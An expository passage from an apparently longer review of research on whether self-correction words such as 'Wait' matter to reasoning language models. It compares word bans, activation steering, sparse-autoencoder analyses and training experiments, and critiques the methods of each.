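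There is also a problem with the larger model's gains, because Yu and colleagues stopped every response at 4,096 tokens. When Liu and colleagues let the same two models write up to 32,000 tokens on AIME 2024, normal responses averaged about 16,400 tokens for the small model and 13,800 for the larger one. Most traces in Yu's experiment must therefore have hit the limit before they reached an answer. Normal accuracy for the small and larger models was 31.7% and 50.8% respectively with the long limit, but 15.1% and 21.6% with the short one. On MMLU-Pro, where guessing would score about 10%, the small model scored 7.7% under the short limit.

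Under such a limit, anything that shortens traces lets more of them finish. So the ban could have raised the score from 21.6% to 23.4% even if it made the reasoning slightly worse. Wang and colleagues used a 32,768-token limit and found that their ban lowered the same 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the same 30 problems from 34.7% to 26.7%.

Ding and colleagues used an intermediate limit of 8,192 tokens and banned eight words and phrases ("wait", "hmm", "hold on", "alternatively", "maybe", "however", "but" and "okay") in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Traces became about a third shorter across six mathematics benchmarks. Scores fell by 1.5 to 1.7 points on four of the benchmarks and rose by 0.8 and 1.8 points on the other two.

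They also report that failures from excessive reflection or from running out of tokens dropped from 86% to 37%. If these are shares of the wrong answers on MATH-500, such failures fell from about 18 to 8 per 100 problems. But accuracy there fell from 79.2% to 77.7%, so other failures must have risen from about 3 to 14. Apparently, many of the problems that used to end in a loop now end in a finished wrong answer. That saves computation, but it suggests that the model often looped because it couldn't solve the problem, not the other way around.

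Put side by side, the AIME 2024 results for the two small R1 models look like this:

| Experiment | Banned | Token limit | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | About 30 words | 4,096 | 15.1% → 10.1% | 21.6% → 23.4% |
| Ding and colleagues | 8 words and phrases | 8,192 | 21.8% → 20.1% | not tested |
| Liu and colleagues | "wait" below 0.9 | 32,000 | 31.7% → 28.3% | 50.8% → 47.1% |
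| Wang and colleagues | 17 words | 32,768 | not tested | 34.7% → 26.7% |

The only gain appears under the tightest length limit. When small distilled models have enough length to finish, banning self-correction phrases probably lowers their scores by a few points on hard competition problems. The control bans suggest that part of this drop comes from disruption caused by the ban itself.

Yu and colleagues also gave each model many attempts per problem and counted how often at least one was right. With 16 attempts, the ban raised the larger model's score on AIME 2024 from 48.1% to 58.8%. They argue that if the markers were necessary, removing them would make right answers harder to find, however many attempts the model had. The argument is reasonable for AIME, whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and hard to guess, although the token limit again favours shorter traces. It is weaker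 for BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, because many of them offer only a few possible answers. On those tasks, a model that finishes more often and varies its answers more will be right by chance more often.

### When banning "thinking tokens" does harm

One study seems to contradict all this. In *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that banning what they call thinking tokens "significantly" impairs reasoning, while banning the same number of other tokens has little effect.

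Qian and colleagues chose which tokens to ban by looking at activations. At each token of a trace, they estimated the mutual information between the model's internal state and its representation of the correct answer, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It was low at most tokens and jumped at no more than 5% of them. They identified the words the model was about to write at those peaks, set the probabilities of those words to zero, and ran the models on GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME 2024.

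After Qian and colleagues removed punctuation and single characters for another experiment, their list of peak words read: "So", "Let", "Hmm", "I", "Okay", "First", "Wait", "But", "Now", "Then", "Since", "Therefore", "If", "Maybe" and "To". At most four or five of the 15 express doubt or a change of course. The others are ordinary connectives in a proof, and a model that can't write "So", "Since", "If", "Then" or "Therefore" will have trouble deriving anything. The mix may partly reflect which part of each trace Qian and colleagues analyzed. Their statistics cover about 500 tokens per trace, probably the opening, where "Okay", "First" and "Let" are common. The R1 models write several thousand tokens on a typical competition problem.

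The comparison with other tokens is also less informative than it sounds. These models have vocabularies of well over 100,000 tokens, most of which would never appear in a solution to a mathematics problem. If Qian and colleagues drew their control tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, banning them would have almost no effect, regardless of what the thinking tokens do. Yu and colleagues used a much stricter test by comparing the markers with equally frequent words, and found that banning the markers hurt performance less than banning the other words.

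The experiment by Lotfi and colleagues supports this explanation because it compares two lists in the same models. They penalised either 50 hand-picked markers or the 50 tokens on which the quantized and full-precision models disagreed most. The second list overlaps with the first but also includes "So" and "The". At high penalties, the second list lowered accuracy, but the marker list did not. They had deliberately left "so" off the marker list because it helps a model conclude. Distinguishing "thinking tokens" from "self-correction phrases" therefore resolves most of the apparent conflict between the studies. It does not explain the small models' losses in the NoWait experiments, since the NoWait list did not include "So" or "Therefore".

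### The recheck in other words

Models keep checking their work when software bans them from writing "Wait". In an example from Yu and colleagues, a model under the ban counts apples and gets 170. It then writes, "There must be a mistake in my understanding", rereads the problem, adds the sister's apples, which it had left out, and gets 350. When Qian and colleagues blocked "Wait", a model wrote "But wait" instead. Liu and colleagues found that "wait" was the next word in 38% of confirming rechecks that opened with "But", so they banned the lower-case form too.

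A longer list of banned words still leaves substitutes available. NoWait bans "any", "another" and "other", but in one of Wang and colleagues' examples the model QvQ-72B-Preview switches languages. In English sentences about a pendulum, it writes the Chinese words for "any" and "another", then refers to friction and "otros factors", using the Spanish for "other". The trace describes the video at length but never works out what happens to the pendulum's energy. It gives the same answer as the original trace, which was almost five times as long.

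Yu and colleagues measured the effect of banning the markers by having a language model sort responses into those with and without reflection. On GSM8K, almost all of the larger model's reflective responses stayed reflective under the ban. The traces in the NoWait experiments got shorter but kept some checks. On one AMC problem with two equations in x and y, Qwen3-32B normally derived essentially the same algebra five times. Under the ban it checked twice, once to discard an impossible root and once to put its solution back into both equations.

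Liu and colleagues went back to points where a model had begun a reflection and had it continue several times from each. At the first "Wait" in one trace about arranging books on a shelf, all four continuations rechecked the work, opening with "Wait", "Let me double-check", "But wait" and "Just to make sure I didn't make a mistake". At a later "Wait" in the same trace, only one of the four continuations reflected, and the other three went on with the calculation. So both the symptom account and the trigger account seem to be right some of the time. The model was going to recheck its work at the first point whatever the opening word, but at the second it might or might not have reflected, and a ban on "Wait" there would probably have removed the recheck.

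If accuracy holds when a word is banned, as it did for QwQ-32B in mathematics, the word isn't necessary for that model's overall accuracy on that set of problems, even though the model normally writes it all the time. This is stronger evidence than finding models that never learned the word. But accuracy is an average, so the word could still be essential on a few problems if the ban helps on a few others. If accuracy falls, the cause could be the missing word, a missing recheck or the disruption of writing around the ban, and only a control ban can begin to separate these causes.

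Neither result shows that reflection is unnecessary, because the models mostly kept reflecting. Yu and colleagues came closest to removing reflection with a written instruction, which turned many of the larger model's reflective GSM8K responses into unreflective ones. Accuracy fell from 91.2% to 87.7%, a drop of 3.5 points, compared with 1.7 points from the outright ban. But an instruction that listed random words lowered it to 87.6%, so the request for formal language may have reduced accuracy for some reason other than the loss of reflection. No word list covers every way to express doubt about a step, which is one reason other researchers have tried to reduce backtracking by changing the model's activations before it produces the words.

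## Steering the internal state behind the words

Steering changes the activations from which the model computes how likely "Wait" is, whereas a ban acts only after the model has computed that probability. An experimenter can push the activations towards more or less doubt, then check whether the words become more or less common and whether the answers change.

### How to build a steering vector

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers (32 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model). Each layer adds its results to the token's residual stream, a vector of several thousand numbers. Researchers can average these vectors over many tokens and compare the averages. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) used such comparisons to increase or decrease how often R1-Distill models backtrack, express uncertainty or test examples.

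The usual method is a difference of means. The experimenter records the activation h at one layer, at N₁ positions where the behaviour occurs or is about to occur and at N₀ positions where it doesn't:

v = (1/N₁) Σ h(with the behaviour) − (1/N₀) Σ h(without it)

Suppose each activation h had only two numbers, averaging (3, 5) before backtracking and (1, 5) elsewhere. The difference between these averages is v = (2, 0). The second number, which might track the subject of the problem, cancels because its average is the same in both groups. While the model writes, the software adds αv to h. A positive α should produce more backtracking and a negative α less.

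The experimenter also has to choose where to add the vector. *ReflCtrl* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) adds it only at the start of each paragraph of the trace, because adding it at every token badly lowered accuracy at high strengths. Small changes can grow as they pass through later layers. When *Reflection Steering* (Hu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) changed the activations at one layer at a time, the change was larger by the final layer for 43 of the 44 layers tested.

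Steering experiments need a control with a random vector. A large enough push in any direction disrupts a model, which may then write "Wait" because its text has gone wrong. Steering with a random vector of the same length shows how much of the effect comes from disruption, and only the remaining effect is evidence about what the steering vector v represents.

### A signal that the base model already has

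Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, compared DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B with Llama-3.1-8B, the base model it was made from. The reasoning model wrote traces for 300 prompts, and GPT-4o marked the sentences that backtracked. Ward and colleagues then ran the same traces through both models and collected layer 10 activations from tokens roughly 8 to 13 places before each backtracking sentence. These tokens usually fall near the start of the previous sentence, before the model has written "Wait".

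The vectors from the two models were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.74 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Steering with either vector made the reasoning model, but not the base model, write many more backtracking words.

The base model therefore seems to represent something that tends to come before a change of course, but it doesn't backtrack in response. Fine-tuning on R1's traces may have connected this existing signal to backtracking, so the model didn't have to learn the whole behaviour from scratch. This fits the finding in *From Emergence to Control* that base-model activations already separate reflective from non-reflective states. The fine-tuned model provides no direct evidence about reinforcement learning, because DeepSeek made it by imitation alone.

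The negative result in the base model is weaker than it looks because Ward and colleagues measured backtracking by counting "wait" and "hmm". They would have missed a base model that responded to the vector with "actually" or "on second thought".

The vector doesn't simply make "Wait" more likely directly. Ward and colleagues checked this with the logit lens, which shows which tokens a vector would favour if it went straight to the model's output. The base model's layer-10 vector did not favour "wait" or "but". Vectors from later layers did, but they were worse at causing backtracking. Random noise raised the use of "wait" a little, but the backtracking vector raised it far more.

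It is still unclear what the vector represents. Ward and colleagues report in an Alignment Forum post that they tested whether it represents something like uncertainty, with inconclusive results. In ordinary traces, the vector is active in many places where no backtracking follows, and the model sometimes backtracks when it is not active.

Under strong steering, uses of "wait" also seem less likely to mark actual backtracking. GPT-4o judged 63% of the passages containing "wait" to be backtracking without steering, but only 48% at the two highest strengths. Ward and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so their experiment shows how a model comes to backtrack but not whether the backtracking helps.

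### What is active just before "wait"

An average over hundreds of positions can hide differences between them. In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) studied the same reasoning model with a crosscoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few "features", each with its own fixed direction, from a dictionary of thousands. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for two models at once. Theirs had 32,768 features and covered layer 15 of the reasoning model and its base model.

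They cut traces off just before "wait" and scored each feature j by its contribution to the word:

m_j = P("wait") − P("wait" when feature j is set to zero)

To avoid running the model tens of thousands of times per trace, they estimated these scores from gradients. They then took the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring features and added each one to the activations while the model looked for three primes that sum to 100.

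Many of the features that promote "wait" soon produced text like "WaitWait", so they seem to act on the word itself. The features that suppress it had more varied effects. Some made the model return to its initial approach, while others made it recall loosely related facts or repeat "I don't know". Adding one feature made the model state that it had found the only solution, and subtracting it made the model generate a question about whether there was another possibility.

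The model can continue in several ways just before "wait", and some of the features that lead it back to an earlier step make the word less likely, which the trigger account doesn't predict. Its state at that point is therefore more than a single level of doubt.

Troitskii and colleagues tested four of the features on 100 MATH-500 problems, adding each one for the first 100 tokens. Without steering, the model's accuracy was 81%. With three features that suppress "wait", accuracy was 79%, 81% and 84%, and the median trace grew by 21% to 39%. With one that promotes "wait", the median trace grew by 45% and accuracy fell to 61%. That loss is hard to interpret because the added vector was 1.5 times as long as the activation, and they did not test a random vector of the same size for comparison.

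### From confidence to the word

Cheng and colleagues built a steering vector without using any examples of backtracking. They took the 0-to-9 confidence ratings described earlier, split the answer proposals at the median rating, and compared activations at the last token of the sentence that asked for the rating:

v_conf = average h (high confidence) − average h (low confidence)

Each average covered up to 100 proposals. For comparison, they built a commitment vector by taking the average activation at final proposals and subtracting the average at proposals where the model went on reasoning. Since words like "Wait" and "But" rarely follow a final proposal, this vector should control them well.

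They then added or subtracted each vector at a single token. At the end of an answer proposal, they measured the probability that the next word would be a backtracking word. At the end of the confidence question, they measured the rating. The table gives the difference between pushing one way and pushing the other:

| Model | Backtracking word, confidence vector | Backtracking word, commitment vector | Rating, confidence vector | Rating, commitment vector |
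|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 58.5 points | 55.6 points | 4.7 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 64.5 points | 64.1 points | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 74.4 points | 81.4 points | 6.1 | 0.6 |

The confidence vector controls the backtracking words about as well as the commitment vector, which was built for that purpose, but the commitment vector barely changes the confidence rating. The two vectors are almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03 in the relevant layers.

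This is what we would expect if "Wait" is a symptom of doubt. Making "Wait" less likely doesn't make the model more confident, even though raising its confidence makes "Wait" less likely. Logit lens results in Olmo also suggest this. The confidence vector corresponds to words like "flawless" at one end and "questionable" at the other, while the commitment vector corresponds to "However" and "But".

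Cheng and colleagues tested two other explanations. The first is that the confidence rating only reflects how likely the model is to write a backtracking word next. A third vector built from that probability had an even larger effect on backtracking words, 79 to 95 points, but moved the rating by only 0.4 to 1.1. The second explanation is that the confidence vector might only represent how far along the model is, because confidence rises during a trace. When they matched the high- and low-confidence proposals by position, the difference in position shrank by 83%, but the vector kept 89% of its effect on backtracking words.

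Steering shows that this direction can control the words, but not how much unsteered models rely on it. In their traces, the strength of the confidence signal at a proposal correlated with stopping there in Olmo (0.49) and Qwen3 (0.64), but not in R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Models also sometimes stop without being confident, after remarking on how much time they have spent.

Making a backtracking word unlikely is also not enough to make a model stop reasoning. Cheng and colleagues took proposals after which the model had backtracked and added the confidence vector at the proposal's last token. In Qwen3, the probability of a backtracking word fell from 83% to 13%, but the share of continuations that finished reasoning within 128 tokens rose only from 7% to 22%, so the model usually kept reasoning without the word. When they instead added a sentence that confidently restated the answer, the backtracking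 word stayed fairly likely, at 69%, but 34% of continuations finished. Even a neutral restatement, "So the answer is" followed by the answer, brought that share to 25%.

### More doubt without better answers

To test whether the extra checking helps, Cheng and colleagues steered the model at every token after it proposed an answer and let it finish. In one example, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B correctly works out that a lunch cost $155. Without steering, it writes that it is confident and stops. With the confidence vector subtracted, it rereads the problem, accepts its calculation, and then writes "Wait, hold on, let me think again".

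These are the average changes when steering began at a proposal in the middle of a trace:

| Model | Tokens, more confidence | Proposals, more confidence | Tokens, less confidence | Proposals, less confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B Think | −1,906 | −6.2 | +3,472 | +6.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | −618 | −2.0 | +2,183 | +4.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | −1,446 | −4.4 | +1,877 | +3.3 |
| Average | −1,323 | −4.2 | +2,511 | +4.8 |

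Accuracy fell by an average of 0.4 points with more confidence and 0.6 points with less. These averages include continuations from final proposals, where little was left to change, so the effect in the middle of a trace could be up to twice as large.

Cheng and colleagues chose steering strengths that kept accuracy nearly constant, which creates a selection problem. At twice the chosen strength, subtracting confidence from Qwen3 added almost 20,000 tokens in the middle of traces and lowered accuracy by 41 points. The results across all the strengths they tried are more informative. The largest gain from steering with the confidence vector in either direction was 0.4 points, while rerunning the models without steering changed accuracy by up to 1.1 points. If these models were stopping too soon because they lacked doubt, adding some amount of doubt should have raised accuracy noticeably.

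The average could still hide many corrections that new errors cancel out. Cheng and colleagues looked at proposals where the model was known to be capable of going either way: wrong answers to problems that it had solved in some trace, and right answers to problems that it had failed in some trace. Pooling their three models gives the following:

| Steering | Wrong proposals that ended right | Right proposals that ended wrong |
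|---|---|---|
| Less confidence | 18.3% | 11.2% |
| None | 16.3% | 8.9% |
| More confidence | 13.0% | 6.9% |

Doubt helps the model correct wrong answers but also leads it to abandon right ones. When the model was steered toward less confidence, 15 more of 744 continuations from wrong proposals ended in a right answer than with no steering, and 15 more of 652 from right proposals ended in a wrong one. These differences are small, and several continuations start from the same proposal, so the exact balance is uncertain. But the rates imply that extra doubt helps overall only if more than about half of such proposals are wrong, and on most of these benchmarks the models are right more than half the time.

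Doubt may be more useful earlier in the trace. When Cheng and colleagues steered models slightly toward confidence from the first token, traces became 8% to 20% shorter, and Olmo's average accuracy fell by 2.3 points. When they waited 5,000 tokens before steering, accuracy fell by 0.7 points. Before a model proposes its first answer, it still has to choose a method and avoid slips, so overconfidence at that stage can do more damage than skipping yet another check of a finished answer.

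Yan and colleagues also found that extra reflection brings little, using a vector built from paragraphs with and without phrases such as "Wait" and "Let me check". Their MATH-500 results are averages over ten runs:

| Model | Length, less reflection | Accuracy, less reflection | Length, more reflection | Accuracy, more reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −31.6% | −3.8 points | +50.4% | +0.9 points |
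| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | −32.2% | −2.2 points | +74.6% | +0.4 points |
| QwQ-32B | −20.9% | −0.3 points | +32.8% | +0.0 points |

Cutting reflection lowered the smallest model's score by almost 4 points, so some of the checking it normally does is useful. Adding reflection raised its score by less than 1 point and used 50% more tokens. "Little benefit on average" therefore describes additional checking better than checking in general, and it fits QwQ-32B much better than the smaller models.

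### Correcting course while being steered

If models had a dedicated mechanism for noticing mistakes, it should be possible to switch it off. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) looked for such a mechanism in Llama-3.3-70B, a chat model without reasoning training. They asked it to explain everyday subjects while steering it towards an unrelated one by adding a sparse-autoencoder feature at every token. In one case, they asked about probability and steered towards body positions. The model began with standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sensible explanation of probability.

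The model openly restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses, and both restarted and improved in 3.8%. It never restarted in 7,892 responses without steering. Four smaller models restarted and improved in under 1% of responses.

McKenzie and colleagues then found 26 features whose activity differed between answers that matched their question and answers paired with the wrong question. Setting these features to zero cut restarts from 7.4% to 5.5%. Switching off random features of similar activity did not reduce successful restarts. The 26 features therefore contribute to self-correction, but about three quarters of the restarts still occurred without them. Some of the features were more active in on-topic text than in off-topic text, which one wouldn't expect from a simple error detector. McKenzie and colleagues don't claim to have isolated a monitoring mechanism.

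Another test shows that off-topic text can be enough to prompt "Wait", even when nothing is interfering with the model's activations. When the opening of steered responses was copied into a fresh run without steering, the model restarted 7% to 13.5% of the time, compared with 2% to 3% in the matched steered runs. About 95% of these restarts improved the answer, compared with about half under steering.

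Why the model stays on topic after correcting itself is harder to explain. In a separate scoring of continuations under steering, the average was 8.7 without any prepared text, 30.4 after an on-topic opening, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. The correction therefore helps beyond putting relevant text in front of the model. The added benefit could come from the correction's wording or from internal processes that it sets off.

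Models can also use restart phrases more often without getting better at recovering. An instruction to stop and get back on track after going off topic raised the restart rate from 7.4% to 31.7%, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed at about half. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on invented examples of self-correction likewise produced more restarts without making them more successful.

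### What else a vector might change

Reflective passages tend to come later in a trace, belong to longer traces and have a more conversational tone than passages without reflection. A "reflection vector" computed as a difference of means includes all of these differences, so steering with it may change length and style along with doubt.

Hu and colleagues tried to remove one source of this mixing. They averaged the activations over reflective and non-reflective passages together, as a rough measure of what all reasoning has in common, and scaled the result to length 1 to get μ. They then subtracted the part of the reflection vector d that pointed the same way:

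d′ = d − (μ · d) μ

On GPQA Diamond with Qwen3-30B-A3B, steering with the uncorrected vector shortened traces by 43% and lowered accuracy from 70.7% to 67.2%. With the corrected vector, traces were 21% shorter and accuracy stayed at 70.7%. Half of the original shortening therefore seems to have come from something other than reflection. However, the difference in accuracy is only 7 questions out of 198, and over three runs the corrected vector also lowered accuracy by 1.5 points.

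Sparse autoencoders have a related problem. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested whether features that are more active in reasoning text respond to the reasoning or just to words like "Wait" and "Let". For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary text, then inserted a few of the words that most activated each feature into ordinary text. Depending on the combination, this made 45% to 90% of the features more active. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on a set of mathematics traces, 77 of the 100 features became more active, 46 of them strongly.

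Their explanation is that training sparse autoencoders favours simple cues. Suppose an activation consists of a fixed cue of size a, such as the presence of "wait", plus a varied part of total size b spread over n directions. Reasoning is more like the varied part because it can take many forms. Training penalises every feature in use, which in their simplified model removes any component smaller than λ/2, where λ is the strength of the penalty. If λ is 0.4b, the cutoff is 0.2b, so a cue with a = b easily survives. A typical component of the varied part has size b/√n. Their formula limits the share of the varied part that survives (measured by squared size) to 48% with 25 directions, 5% with 100 and less than 0.01% with 400.

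Ma and colleagues examined 248 features that had not responded to the inserted words. Another language model wrote ordinary text meant to activate each feature and paraphrases of reasoning meant to leave it inactive. None of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature.

This standard is demanding, because a determined adversary with ten rounds of attempts can probably find exceptions to most descriptions of a feature. A feature that represents "about to reconsider" should also respond to an inserted "Wait", because the word makes reconsideration more likely. Ma and colleagues also don't rule out that reasoning is spread over many features. But their results do undermine the inference from "this feature is active in reasoning text" to "this feature performs reasoning".

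That criticism applies to some vectors in this section more than others. Yan and colleagues took activations from the first token of each reflective paragraph, which is often "Wait" itself, so their vector probably represents the word to some extent. Ward and colleagues took theirs from the sentence before. The criticism applies least to the confidence vector, because Cheng and colleagues built it from answers to a question about confidence. But adding that vector also made Olmo restate its answers more assertively, so the experiments can't fully separate the effect of confidence from the effect of assertive wording.

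## Training models with and without the words

Experiments with bans and steering use models that have already learned to write "Wait". Such a model might do worse without the word only because it learned to reason with it. Training experiments avoid this problem by comparing models that learned to write the word with models that never did, or by changing the training data before a model learns to write it.

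### Large gains without "wait"

Kou and colleagues found a median gain of 42.9 points on MATH-500 across 18 zero-RL runs, which apply reinforcement learning directly to a base model. The runs started from nine base models in the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral families, each of which wrote "wait" less than once per 20,000 tokens. In 17 of the runs, the trained model also stayed below that rate.

Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, which wrote the word only four times, rose from 10.8% to 91.4%. The starting score is misleadingly low because Kou and colleagues tested the base model with the prompt template used for Open-Reasoner-Zero. The same base model scored 35.8% with another template, which would make the gain 56 points instead of 81.

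The template affects the median gain too. Three of the runs started from Qwen2.5-7B, each with its own prompt:

| Run from Qwen2.5-7B | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | 13.2% | 81.8% | 68.6 points |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 48.2% | 77.2% | 29.0 points |
| General-Reasoner | 61.6% | 75.6% | 14.0 points |

The final scores are fairly close, but the gains differ by a factor of five. Some of the 42.9-point gain probably came from these models learning to finish and to give the answer in the expected form, so it overstates how much their reasoning improved.

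Comparing final scores avoids the problem. These three models all descend from Qwen2.5-32B:

| Model | Training | MATH-500 | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning only | 91.4% | under 0.01 |
| QwQ-32B | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 89.6% | 4.42 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Fine-tuning on R1's traces | 89.5% | 3.25 |

The model that almost never writes "wait" does as well as the two that write it very often. But all three score near the maximum, and the 8,192-token limit may have cut off some of the longer traces. The table doesn't show that the models would do equally well on harder problems.

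*Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) compares distilled models, which are fine-tuned on a stronger model's traces, with zero-RL models. On AIME 2024, the distilled models often wrote "wait" and "maybe", while the zero-RL models almost never wrote either word or "alternatively". The paper suggests that distilled models explore alternatives more actively and change direction more often. That may be right, but a distilled model learns much more from its teacher than a few words, so the comparison can't show that the words caused the advantage.

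A model that doesn't write "wait" may also still reflect. When Kou and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-Math models, almost all the listed phrases that opened sentences were "however", which can also introduce a change of course. They counted words but did not measure how often these models revised their work.

The model picked up "wait" in only one run, which started from Qwen3-4B-Base. After training, it wrote the word 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens, mostly in genuine self-corrections such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here." The 14-billion-parameter version, trained with the same recipe, stayed under the threshold. Kou and colleagues suspect that Qwen3-4B-Base had already learned the word from synthetic reasoning text but rarely used it.

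### Where the word comes from

OLMo-3 rarely wrote "wait" before mid-training, a later stage in which the developers continued pre-training on selected data that included reasoning traces. The model used the word at most 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens during the main stage of pre-training, and 4.03 times after mid-training. MATH-500 accuracy rose from 0.1% to 35.7% during mid-training, but other features of the new data could also have caused that gain. A panel of people read 27 uses of "wait" from the mid-trained model and judged only 15 to be reflective.

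Models also commonly learn the word from fine-tuning on reasoning traces. Of 14 models whose base model didn't use it, 13 did after such training, at a median rate of 3.54 times per 1,000 tokens. The exception, NVIDIA's OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, opens many sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead.

Reinforcement learning can make "wait" much more frequent if the base model already uses it. In the released OLMo-3 RL-Zero run, the word's rate rose from about 5 to 13 per 1,000 tokens while accuracy rose from 52% to 85%. But when Kou and colleagues trained the same base model with their own recipe, the rate after 400 steps was 0.81 times its starting value, compared with 1.58 times at the same step in the released run. A rise in "wait" during training therefore depends partly on the recipe and doesn't measure how much reasoning the model has learned.

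*On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) is more favourable to reinforcement learning. It gives three examples of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct checking itself, correcting errors and backtracking after reinforcement learning without fine-tuning on traces. Three chosen examples can show that the behaviour occurs, but not how often it occurred before training. The finding is also compatible with the training histories, because a model could learn to correct itself without adopting "wait".

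### The transplant experiment

The histories are observational, since the models differ in much more than one word. Kou and colleagues therefore gave the word to a model that lacked it. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 512 correct traces whose sentences opened with "Wait,", then ran 400 steps of reinforcement learning with a reward for right answers. They had predicted that the word would become more frequent. It disappeared:

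| | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| "Wait" per 1,000 tokens | 7.52 | 0 (in 3.07 million tokens) |
| Accuracy | 41.0% | 77.6% |
| Average response | 2,466 tokens | 767 tokens |

The training method, GRPO, samples several responses to each problem and compares their rewards. It makes every token in a better-than-average response more likely and every token in a worse one less likely, whatever each token contributed. Whether "wait" spreads therefore depends roughly on

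P(reward | response contains "wait") − P(reward | response does not)

This creates a confound with length. Responses were cut off at 3,072 tokens, and unfinished ones received no reward. After fine-tuning, 48.4% of responses reached that limit. Suppose that finished responses are right 80% of the time with or without "wait", but that only 50% of responses with the word finish, compared with 90% of those without it. Responses with "wait" would then receive a reward 40% of the time, and the others 72% of the time. Reinforcement learning would remove the word even though finished responses were just as accurate with it.

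Kou and colleagues tested this by raising the limit to 8,192 tokens. Among finished responses, the rate of "wait" still fell from 7.45 per 1,000 tokens to below 0.01, and accuracy rose from 43.9% to 68.2%. They gave another copy of the model the same traces with "Next," in place of "Wait,". That copy's accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.6%, and by the end it never used "wait" in 8.2 million tokens. The two copies improved by about the same amount, so the gain did not depend on starting with the word.

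The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning penalised the word "wait" itself and not just long responses, but the evidence for this is weaker. Even with the higher length limit, 23.3% of responses were unfinished at the start of training and earned no reward. Counting "wait" only in finished responses corrects the measurement but doesn't remove the pressure to be brief during training. A version with only 64 traces started with fewer unfinished responses (18.5%) and also stopped using the word, which makes length a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

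If "Next," could replace "Wait," in the training traces, "Wait," may often have opened a sentence without starting a real recheck. In the version trained with the shorter limit, reinforcement learning also removed most uses of "Next,". The transplant shows that a model can drop "wait" and become much more accurate, but not that it can do so without checking its work.

### Teaching the behaviour

There is better evidence that checking and backtracking themselves help a model learn. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two base models with the same reinforcement learning on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example, (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 makes 32. Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60% accuracy and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%.

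Before training, Qwen already checked intermediate results and abandoned failing approaches much more often than Llama did. To test whether this explained Qwen's better results after reinforcement learning, Gandhi and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that contained these behaviours. After the same reinforcement learning, this "primed" Llama matched or exceeded Qwen.

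Llama's improvement probably did not come simply from seeing correct answers or having more tokens. Priming it with solutions that ended in wrong answers worked as well as priming it with correct ones, provided they contained the same behaviours. Priming it with placeholder text of the same length left its score at about 30% to 35%, roughly the same as without priming.

Placeholder text is a weak control because it contains no arithmetic. All five sets of behaviours included backtracking, so the experiment can't show whether another behaviour, such as setting subgoals, would have been enough without it. A further test is more convincing. Gandhi and colleagues continued Llama's pre-training on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical web text, rewritten into a common format of question, thought and answer. After reinforcement learning, Llama reached Qwen's level if the text was rich in the behaviours,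 but showed limited improvement if the text contained few of them.

These findings fit with the zero-RL runs if we distinguish writing self-correction phrases from checking. Qwen2.5 base models almost never write "wait", yet the one that Gandhi and colleagues studied already checked its work. Early in training it wrote remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". As it improved, it came to try one combination after another until it found the answer, without commenting on the failures. Counting self-correction phrases would have made this look like a decline in checking.

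The evidence comes from one small game, Countdown, and models with 3 billion parameters. Trial and error works well in Countdown, so backtracking may help more there than in a proof, where trying many combinations is little use.

### Copying the words without the reasoning

Fine-tuning on another model's traces teaches words and behaviour together, but researchers can edit the traces to separate them. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, did this with 4,618 correct traces from QwQ-32B-Preview. (They are a different group from the Li and colleagues who studied translation.) They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each edited version and averaged its accuracy over four sets of mathematics problems:

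| Traces used for fine-tuning | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7% |
| Unedited | 66.3% |
| 20% of reasoning keywords removed | 62.3% |
| 50% of reasoning keywords removed | 65.9% |
| All reasoning keywords removed | 63.0% |
| 67% of steps shuffled | 57.2% |
| 67% of steps deleted | 53.5% |

The keywords included "wait", "but" and "let me think again". The model trained on data without any of them kept about two thirds of the gain. The loss of the other third may be noise, since removing a fifth of the keywords appeared to do slightly more damage than removing them all. Two of the four problem sets have only 30 and 40 problems but count as much as the larger ones.

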